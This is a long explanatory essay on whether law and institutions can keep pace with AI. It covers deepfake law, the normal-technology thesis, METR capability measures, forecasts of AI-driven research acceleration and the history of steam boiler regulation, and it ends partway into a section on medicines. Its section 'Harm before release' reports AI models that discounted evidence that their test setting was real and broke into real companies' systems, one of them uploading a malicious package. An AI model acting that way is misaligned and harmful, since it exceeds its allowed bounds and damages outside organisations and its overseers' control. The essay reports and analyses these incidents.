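# Can Institutions Keep Pace with AI?

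## What does it mean for institutions to keep pace with a technology?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve from month to month, while the institutions that govern their use mostly take years to act. A legislature may spend two or three years on a statute, and a court can spend as long on a single dispute. Scholars have debated such mismatches for a century, mostly in other technologies, and they disagree about how much harm the gap does and whether it exists at all.

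An institution is a lasting body or set of rules that organises public life, such as a legislature, a court, a regulator, a standards body or a profession like medicine. Institutional adaptation means the changes an institution makes to its rules, staff and procedures in response to a technology. A regulator that hires its first machine-learning engineers is adapting just as much as a parliament that passes a statute, though the hiring gets less press coverage.

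Rules fall into two broad kinds, hard law and soft law. Hard law is binding, and a court or regulator can enforce it. Soft law consists of standards, codes and pledges that set expectations but governments cannot directly enforce. Soft law is usually quicker to write, but it does not necessarily work well in practice.

### Where the worry comes from

The first well-known name for this worry was "cultural lag", which the American sociologist William Ogburn used in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that material culture, such as tools and factories, usually changes first, and that the "adaptive culture", the customs and laws by which people adjust to material conditions, follows later. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Factory machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers by the late nineteenth century, but most states kept older rules of employer liability until they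 began to pass workers' compensation laws around 1910. Ogburn's lag is a period of time, but identifying one also requires a judgement that the old rule no longer fits, so people who disagree about the rule will disagree about whether there is a lag.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, was more concerned with knowledge than with speed. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). By the time the need is obvious, people have built their businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Passing laws sooner does not solve this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, because early laws rest on guesses. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that people can easily reverse when they turn out to be wrong.

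The "pacing problem" is the claim that technology changes faster than law and regulation can follow. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* as a situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". In a 2011 volume he co-edited, he argued that technology was speeding up while legal institutions were slowing down. Administrative lawyers call this slowing "ossification". In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) traces how US agencies came to a point where they must complete so many analyses and reviews for each new rule, and then face a likely lawsuit, that they often avoid making rules.

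The European Union's AI Act is a standard example. The European Commission's 2021 draft dealt with AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI, meaning models usable for many tasks. ChatGPT came out after the draft and reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) reports that negotiators were still fighting over how to cover general-purpose models in the last weeks of talks. It names two ways to close such a gap, which are to speed up oversight or to slow the technology's development or deployment. The second faces far more political and industry opposition.

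### Four stages of delay, four tests of success

The response to a technology can be too slow at any of four stages. People have to notice a harm, and someone with authority has to decide on a rule. Officials and companies then have to put the rule into effect, which takes staff, guidance and often a grace period. Once the rule is in use, someone has to correct it where it proves too narrow, too broad or out of date.

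The stages of an institution's response overlap, but the distinction matters because they have different remedies. Better monitoring of AI incidents helps institutions notice problems sooner, but it doesn't help a deadlocked legislature act. People also disagree about when to start measuring the delay. Those who regard AI as a "normal technology" count from when a capability is widely used rather than from when a system first has it.

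"Keeping pace" is just as elastic. Four tests, from the weakest to the strongest, cover most of what people mean by it:

1. A rule exists. Some statute, regulation or court ruling covers the conduct on paper.
2. The rule applies. It is in force, and it binds the people or companies who cause the harm.
3. Someone enforces it. Prosecutors, regulators or private claimants use it often enough that offenders take notice.
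4. The harm falls. Fewer people suffer it than would have done without the rule.

A minister who points to a new statute and a campaigner who points to new victims may both be right, because they are applying different tests. The last of the four tests matters most to victims, but it is also the hardest to measure because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the rule. None of the four accounts for a rule's unwanted effects. A rule that reduces a harm can also suppress lawful speech or useful products.

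### A worked example: sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. In late 2017 a user of the discussion site Reddit who called himself "deepfakes" edited the faces of famous actresses into pornographic videos and posted them there. A journalist reported on the videos within weeks, in December, and in February 2018 Reddit banned the forum where he had posted them.

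Deciding took much longer, at least in Washington. A senator introduced a bill on malicious deepfakes in December 2018, but it did not pass. Virginia and California passed their own laws in 2019. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2024, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026), and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Most of these seven and a half years passed before anyone introduced the bill that became law.

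The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). The ban took effect immediately, but online platforms had a year to prepare for their duties. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to give people a way to request removal, and to take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces these duties.

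A federal rule has existed since May 2025 and has applied in full since May 2026, about eight and a half years after the first videos. Enforcement has been more mixed, with criminal enforcement further along.

In April 2026 an Ohio man, James Strahler, became what prosecutors believe to be the first person convicted under the Act. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio reports in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* that he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. He used them to harass at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025, and he also made obscene images of children from his community. In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years. His case is not a clean test of the new law, because the Act did not exist for the first five months of the harassment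 and he also pleaded guilty to two older offences, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse.

Other cases have followed. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) described a "flurry" of federal prosecutions by July and doubts about some of them. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reported that in June the department seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women.

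The public record of action against platforms consists mainly of warnings. The FTC (2026) wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, shortly before the deadline, and opened a complaints website on the day of the deadline. A day later, the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The Act punishes people who publish such images or threaten to, but it does not ban the tools, so the agency objected that the companies had no process for removal requests. Continued violations could cost up to $53,088 each. In September the agency was still asking the public to report platforms that missed the 48-hour limit (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). None of these notices mentions a fine or a lawsuit against a platform. Letters may well change behaviour,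 particularly at large companies with legal departments, but they are weak evidence that an anonymous site, which can ignore them, will comply.

There is very little evidence on whether the harm has fallen. *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026), from the strongly partisan outlet YAC News, includes survivors' accounts of spending months seeking removals, but these cover only some cases and don't provide a rate. Complaint numbers wouldn't be enough either, because a new complaints website raises the number of reports even if the number of victims doesn't change. Finding out would require repeated surveys of victims or an outside count of how many valid removal requests platforms meet within 48 hours.

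Efforts to correct the law have begun anyway, some to extend it and others to limit it. The Senate has passed another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue, but by late November 2026 House leaders had not scheduled a vote. Minnesota went further than Congress and banned nudification technology itself. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to block that law, and Masnick (2026), a technology writer with no sympathy for the apps, thinks the company has a good case because the ban is so broad. Free-speech advocates similarly worry that the federal Act, which gives platforms 48 hours to decide, may lead them to delete whatever anyone complains about.

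### The objection that law does not lag

Some legal scholars do not think deepfakes show the law falling behind technology, although they seem to be a clear example. These scholars argue that existing laws may cover a technology even if none of them name it.

Frank Easterbrook, a US federal judge, argued in 1996 that law students would learn more about the internet from studying contract, property and tort (the law of civil wrongs) than from a separate course on cyberspace. He compared such a course to one on "the law of the horse", which would collect cases on horse sales, horse races and people kicked by horses. Dickinson has extended the argument to AI. He writes that defamation law already covers a chatbot's false and damaging claims about someone, because liability requires that the defendant published the statement and was at fault, not that a human wrote it. In 1983 a Georgia court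 found that a phone company could be liable for printing a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear" in its directory, even though nobody had meant to say that. Similarly, negligence and product liability law apply when a self-driving car crashes, and a century-old ban on unfair or deceptive practices covers websites designed to trick their customers.

Dickinson also thinks that laws written for one technology do damage, because they go out of date and established companies get to shape them. His example is an early elevator law. In 1901 Minnesota required licensed elevator operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. He sees the alarm over deepfakes as another panic like those over comic books and the printing press. On this view, the slowness of courts is partly a virtue, because they wait for a real injury and known facts before they rule.

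Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, also questions the race metaphor. She argues that law and technology shape each other, so law is never simply behind. Patents, liability rules and public funding all help determine what gets built. For example, a 1996 US statute, usually called Section 230, shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. That made it cheap to run a site full of strangers' uploads, and it later left many deepfake victims with nobody to sue but an anonymous user. An existing law, more than a missing one, caused their trouble with the platforms. Dickinson has criticised Section 230 on these grounds and could fairly count this case as evidence for his side.

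Prosecutors' records also partly support the objection. The Justice Department obtained a guilty plea for ordinary cyberstalking from a Michigan man who had used AI-generated pornography against his victim. In *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison*, the U.S. Attorney's Office in southern Ohio reported a sentence under child-pornography law for a man who had shared real abuse images and used AI to make others from pictures of children he knew. Neither case needed a deepfake statute, but both involved conduct the law already punished severely. Stalking and defamation law are much harder to apply to someone who posts a single fake nude of an adult, labels it as fake and makes no threat, so a specific rule is most useful in such cases.

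### Someone has to apply the law

The best reply to Dickinson starts from his own distinction between rules and standards. A rule, such as a posted speed limit, settles the details in advance, while a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves them to whoever judges the case. Dickinson cites the legal economist Louis Kaplow, who argues that rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply. General law consists largely of standards, so relying on it still leaves the work of adapting to a technology, but moves that work from legislatures to courts, police forces and regulators. They need the institutional capacity to do it, meaning the staff, expertise, money, time and authority.

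That capacity is often limited. In *AI v. the Law*, a short commentary from April 2026, Long treats the "bandwidth" of enforcement bodies as a separate problem from whether the rules are clear, and notes that culprits online are often hard to identify. In Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), experts warned that such prosecutions are becoming more difficult. Even the Strahler case, which eventually succeeded, started badly. According to Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, local police charged him with misdemeanours that January, but he continued harassing his victims after getting out of jail. Police brought more misdemeanour charges in April, and the case went to the FBI only in June, after more women had come forward. General law was available from the start and police used it, but the abuse continued for months.

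Remedies differ as well. A lawsuit can bring damages years later, if the victim can find the defendant and the defendant can pay. Someone depicted in a fake nude usually wants the image gone this week, and it is hard to see a court deriving a 48-hour removal duty from negligence doctrine. Such a short deadline risks wrongful deletion, the kind of side effect Dickinson warns about.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because both accept that legislatures will usually be slower than the technology. Marchant wants more adaptive kinds of governance because detailed statutes for technologies that nobody yet understands will "be obsolete in six months". Dickinson would leave most of the adapting to judges. If general law covers most AI harms from the outset, the first two tests are easy to pass, and passing them shows little about whether institutions are keeping up. The answer then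 depends on enforcement and on whether the harm falls.

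## Which speed matters: what AI can do, or how widely it is used?

If the test of keeping pace is whether people suffer less harm, a lot depends on whether institutions' time to respond is counted from when AI gains a capability or from when it is widely used. A model's capability, meaning what it can do when tested, can jump on the day a company finishes training a new version. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy and the changes people and organisations make to use it, usually takes years. Institutions are in serious trouble if they have to match capability growth, but they may have time if they only have to match diffusion.

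In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case for watching how widely AI is used. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the idea that it is like a separate species or a superintelligence in the making. They expect its effects to be large but to arrive gradually, even if the models keep improving fast.

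### The normal-technology argument

In a follow-up that September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restated their thesis as a claim about cause and effect. Set out in steps, the part that concerns institutions runs roughly like this:

1. Benefits and harms arise at deployment, when people put an AI system to use in real work or in products, and not when a company develops it.
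2. Consequential deployment is slow, because people have to learn new habits and organisations have to change how they work.
3. Slow deployment gives institutions feedback about what is going wrong, and time to act on it.
4. So the speed of capability growth matters less than it seems.

The second step rests on older research into how innovations spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides this process into four stages, which are methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. A large language model is a method, and a code editor built on it is a product. Individuals who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. Adaptation comes last and often requires organisations or laws to change. Better models speed up the first stages but do little to speed up adaptation. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century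 technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

The two authors are expanding the essay into a book for 2027, and their public position has changed little. In January 2026, Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026) advertised a conversation with Kapoor that presented AI as "more like electricity or the internet than a runaway superintelligence".

The thesis is harder to test than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing model should make anyone more sympathetic to it nor a breakthrough make anyone more sceptical, because their prediction concerns impacts. That is consistent, but it means the AI breakthroughs of 2026 in mathematics and elsewhere are not evidence for or against the thesis. Testing it requires evidence about use and harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe the thesis as partly a prescription for how to treat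 AI, and some critics of the industry dislike it for that reason. The education writer Audrey Watters does not believe in superintelligence, but her *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026) treats "normal" as a rhetorical choice that people are free to refuse.

### Harm before release

In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests by their developers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases involving its Claude models. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment.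 Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

The intrusions came from testing and did not depend on any customer adopting anything, so they are a counterexample to the claim that harms arise only at deployment.

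People can disagree about how damaging this counterexample is. Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, two prominent critics of AI companies, blame poor security. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, they argue that talk of models "going rogue" shifts responsibility from the companies to their products. That reading fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well. They hold that many limits on an AI system's power should lie outside the system, where it cannot remove them by getting smarter, and a properly isolated test network is such a limit. But they also write that controlling AI without first giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That claim is hard to reconcile with four separate incidents in which one of the leading AI companies failed at a very simple form of control, keeping a hacking exercise off the internet.

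The premise still holds if "deployment" includes a developer's own testing and internal use. This seems the sensible fix, but it makes the argument less reassuring. The original version placed the danger in hospitals, banks and other organisations that already answer to regulators, whereas far fewer outsiders watch a test inside an AI company.

### A billion users

AI use appears to have spread quickly. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, more than a billion people use AI, and no regulator had to approve it first.

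Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but what matters is how many of them use it, for how long and for what. They particularly object to the much-shared chart of ChatGPT's first two months, because it compares a free app with social networks, which are useless until a user's friends join, and with Netflix, which charged a subscription. Two months is also too short for anyone to have reorganised their work.

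Their detailed figures are more persuasive than the point about the chart. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but mostly for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from going further, so in medicine the old institutions are part of the reason diffusion is slow.

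These numbers are from 2024 and 2025, though, and one has already changed. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. If one product change could do that, users' slow learning was not the main barrier. A company can remove some of what slows diffusion whenever it chooses.

Slow adoption by hospitals is also weak evidence of how quickly people who want to do harm will adopt AI. James Strahler, the Ohio man convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, needed only a phone and some apps, and had no organisation's workflow to redesign. The barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are largely caution, liability and professional habit, which slow careful users most. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on the harms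 of today's generative AI, such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs.

A more general objection is that gradual effects do not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay that accepts much of the policy advice in *AI as Normal Technology*, calls that inference a non sequitur. But it concedes that *AI as Normal Technology* is "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. This is a large concession on institutional pace, because if the labour market is still recognisable then, many labour, tax and education rules would have a decade to adjust.

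### Time to act

Even if diffusion is slow, the extra time helps only if institutions use it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, points to a mismatch between capabilities that improve over months and legislation that takes years. Feedback on sexual deepfakes came within weeks, but the federal law still took seven and a half years.

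The normal-technology argument has some internal tension. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slow partly because institutions are "sclerotic", but a sclerotic institution is also slow to write and enforce rules. The same regulator could hold up a useful medical product for years because it needs permission, and miss a harmful consumer product that doesn't. Whether slowness protects people therefore depends on whether a product has to wait for approval before it is released.

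Narayanan and Kapoor also write in the guide that they first thought the feeling that AI is arriving faster was a cognitive bias, but later decided they were wrong. People who adopted the internet in the 1990s faced high prices and slow connections, and learned to use it as it gradually improved. New AI capabilities now reach everyone at once, so the buffer that spread out people's decisions about adoption is gone. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to users, but it also applies to regulators, who used to be able to learn from a few early adopters before everyone else joined in.

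Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that acting earlier would not have helped much, because nobody knew what to act on. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, but by September 2025 the two judged that this had not happened. Few expected so many people to take up AI companions, or chatbots to reinforce some users' delusions. A legislature that rushed to regulate AI in 2022 might well have passed a strict law on election deepfakes and nothing on companions. So they recommend "resilience", which means building the ability to absorb and respond to surprises instead of trying to predict and prevent every harm. They say this makes AI a more serious challenge for institutions, which have to react nimbly. Their third step is therefore better read as an opportunity that institutions have to take than as a forecast that institutions will cope.

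### How fast capability grows

The usual measure of how fast AI's abilities are growing comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs to complete tasks at which the model should succeed half the time.

To find an AI agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to complete more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives the agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve of its success rate against the human times. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed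 results on the rest. The hours measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and the AI usually takes much less time.

Time horizons have grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days, or seven months, historically and about 135 days in 2025. The most recent figure, four months, is for METR's earlier plot and comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. According to the same article, some capabilities are still growing exponentially in the November 2026 update.

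The rate is more trustworthy than the horizons. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. A systematic error in those times, however, could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The tasks are also too easy to measure the best models reliably. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. A model released two and a half months earlier had a horizon of about five hours. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

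METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the result.

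### The arithmetic of a slow law

If a measure doubles every *d* months and a law takes *L* months to pass, the measure grows 2^(L/d)-fold in that time. The EU AI Act took about 39 months from proposal to publication. A measure that doubles every seven months would double about 5.6 times in that period (39/7) and grow about 48-fold. One that doubles every four months would double 9.75 times and grow about 860-fold.

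| Time to make the law | Growth if the measure doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months (TAKE IT DOWN Act, from introduction to signature) | 3-fold | 7-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| 39 months (EU AI Act, from proposal to publication) | 48-fold | 860-fold |

The seven-month column fits 2021 to 2024, when the EU was negotiating. The four-month column shows how far AI would advance during an equally slow negotiation if it began now and the recent trend held. From Cotra's figure of 12 hours, the length of tasks that models can handle would grow to about 10,000 hours, or five working years, by the end of the negotiation. This extrapolates far beyond anything METR can measure.

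Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference over such a long period. With a 10% error either way in the four-month figure, growth could be anywhere from about 470-fold to 1,800-fold, and halving the doubling time squares the growth factor. The calculation is more useful for setting a deadline. A legislature that wanted no more than tenfold growth between proposal and publication would have about 23 months at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one. Legislatures can finish a simple bill in that time, but probably not a comprehensive statute.

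None of these figures measures harm. The time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can complete in a test where the instructions are clear and a computer can check the answer. Harm also depends on who has access to the model, what they want to do with it and how well other people can defend themselves. Fake nudes became a serious problem without long time horizons, because an app can make one from an ordinary photograph in a moment. AI hacking may do little harm until models can complete a whole intrusion by themselves, and a great deal afterwards. During a 48-fold rise in the time horizon, one harm could therefore stay the same while another suddenly increases.

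Even as a measure of capability, the multiple is uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

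The gap is wider still for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at the four-month rate, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. METR itself gives reasons to expect such a gap. Its tasks are tidier than most jobs and need less background knowledge. Naam's comparison is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor, especially since few organisations are keener to use AI than the companies that make it.

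### When the first adopter is the AI company

AI companies can also use their models to build better models. If that works well enough, each generation speeds up the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it to produce superintelligence, because some of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems, and a better design cannot remove them. In a footnote to the guide, they add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement would make this more likely.

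METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, drew on unusually deep access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main conclusion is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing research.

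This report was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, *AI 2027*, changed its forecast. Five days after the report, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before this update, the group member who expected the AI researcher soonest had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

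They first infer from METR's estimate that AI is now progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. In August, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They then projected several trends forward, including the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can automate and the extra productivity that staff report. Those simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027. The methods share much of their evidence, a good deal of it from one company, which makes their agreement less impressive.

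Time horizons play a smaller part in these forecasts than they used to. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had already listed "huge weaknesses" in the method, including that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to a fully automated programmer. The group's record is mixed but not bad. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. They now think AI's effect on research is five months ahead of the scenario.

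Faster automation of research need not lead to runaway growth. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. Experiments need computing power, and adding more or better researchers does not add chips. He thinks the doubling of speed so far rules out the strongest version of this objection, but a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. This is the sort of external obstacle that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

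This case is awkward for institutions because the diffusion takes place inside AI companies. A company that uses its own model for research doesn't have to persuade customers, satisfy a professional body or, for the most part, ask a regulator. Most of the constraints that slow adoption in the normal-technology argument are missing, so in this one workplace capability and use advance at nearly the same speed.

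Feedback is scarce there too. Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In its stock-market listing documents, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily check, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

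## How did law and standards catch up with earlier technologies?

Much of the confidence that institutions will adapt to AI comes from history. Steam engines, medicines and cars all killed many people, and became far safer after governments, engineers and insurers wrote rules for them. But the first rules seldom worked, and effective ones sometimes came decades later.

### Steam boilers

James Watt built his engines for low-pressure steam and opposed high pressure because he feared explosions. His patent expired in 1800, and rivals soon built more powerful high-pressure engines. The first commercially successful steamboat sailed in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened in 1816, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that such explosions had killed about 3,270 people by 1848.

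At first nobody knew why boilers burst. Nancy Leveson, a software-safety researcher, recounts this history in the IEEE *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Engineers fitted safety valves and lead plugs designed to melt if a boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. In 1830 the Treasury agreed to pay the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society of mechanics and scientists, to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including one that water turned into explosive hydrogen. They recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties. Congress passed no law until after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing at least 150 people.

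The law that followed that July was weak. According to Mashaw's *Administration and "The Democracy"* (2008), federal judges appointed the inspectors, and boat owners paid them five dollars for each boiler they passed. The Act did not define a safe boiler, and an owner who disliked one inspector could steam to another district and pay a more lenient one. Negligent captains and engineers could be charged with manslaughter, but juries were reluctant to convict. Prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years and won nine, and six of those convicted later escaped some or all of their punishment. The Act's requirement to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped may even have caused explosions.

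Congress tried again in August 1852, after seven explosions in eight months killed more than 700 people, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The new Act created a federal inspection service under a board that could write rules. Local inspectors licensed engineers and pilots, and could revoke their licences. The Act also set the permitted working pressure of a standard new boiler at 110 pounds per square inch, and required inspectors to test every high-pressure boiler each year by filling it with water at one and a half times its permitted pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or cracks under test instead of exploding.

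The government soon reported a dramatic success, with 1,571 deaths in the five years before the Act and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it. Mashaw thinks the Act saved lives but warns that the earlier number came from newspapers, which exaggerated. In the late 1850s, newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did.

Better figures come from Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, who used shipping directories to correct the record and also estimated traffic. Multiplying their death rates by their traffic estimates gives about 900 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in 1848–1852 and 230 in 1853–1857. That is a fall of about three-quarters, while traffic grew by almost half. (The same method gives about 240 deaths for the whole of 1852, so the figure of 700 in eight months probably includes other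 kinds of accident.)

Langlois and colleagues credit the 1852 Act with only part of the fall in explosions. Explosions per person-mile had already fallen by about 90% between 1825 and 1852. Boilermakers had switched to better iron, and a new kind of pump kept water flowing into the boiler while a boat was docked. Older pumps stopped with the engine, so the water level fell and the fire weakened the exposed metal. When they projected the earlier trend forward, the actual explosion rate was 77% below the projection in 1853 but only 42% below it by 1860. The 1838 Act had no detectable effect. They conclude that the 1852 Act sped up an improvement already under way, and that the government may have done more good by paying for research and publicising it. The Act and the research were both federal programmes, so these findings give little support to the view that the government should have left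 the industry alone.

The 1852 Act covered passenger steamboats but not factories, where private insurers acted before the government did. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, grew out of a discussion club whose members believed that boilers burst because they were too weak for the pressure inside them, and that regular inspection could find the weak ones. Insurance gave factory owners a reason to let inspectors in, and the company had a reason to inspect properly because it would pay for any explosion. Fifty years later, Fitch reported in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* that inspection used up about half of all premiums. In 1915 alone, inspectors found 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 as dangerous.

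But insurers could protect only those who bought a policy. In 1880 Hartford recorded 170 explosions across the country, which killed 259 people (Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*). In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state then adopted a short set of boiler rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) followed with a national code. Some boilermakers and railway managers fought it, and one Philadelphia engineer accused the society of trying to sabotage his company, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. The first edition, dated 1914, came out in 1915 and was 114 pages long.

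ASME could not enforce its code, so it depended on states to make it law. In 1915 and 1916, for example, California brought together a boiler manufacturer, Hartford, Standard Oil, unions and public officials to draft its safety orders, which it printed with the ASME code (California Department of Industrial Relations). Boiler and pressure-vessel accidents in North America killed 127 people in the ten years to about 2001 (ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports*), about half as many as died in the United States in 1880 alone. The code explains only part of this decline, because electric motors also replaced steam engines in most factories.

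### Medicines

More than a hundred bills on impure food and drugs failed in Congress between 1879 and 1906, when the Pure Food and Drug Act passed. It banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs and made sellers disclose certain ingredients, such as alcohol, opium and cocaine. It did not require anyone to test a medicine, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that it did not cover false claims about what a drug could cure. Congress amended the Act the next year to cover such claims, but officials had to prove that the seller intended to defraud.

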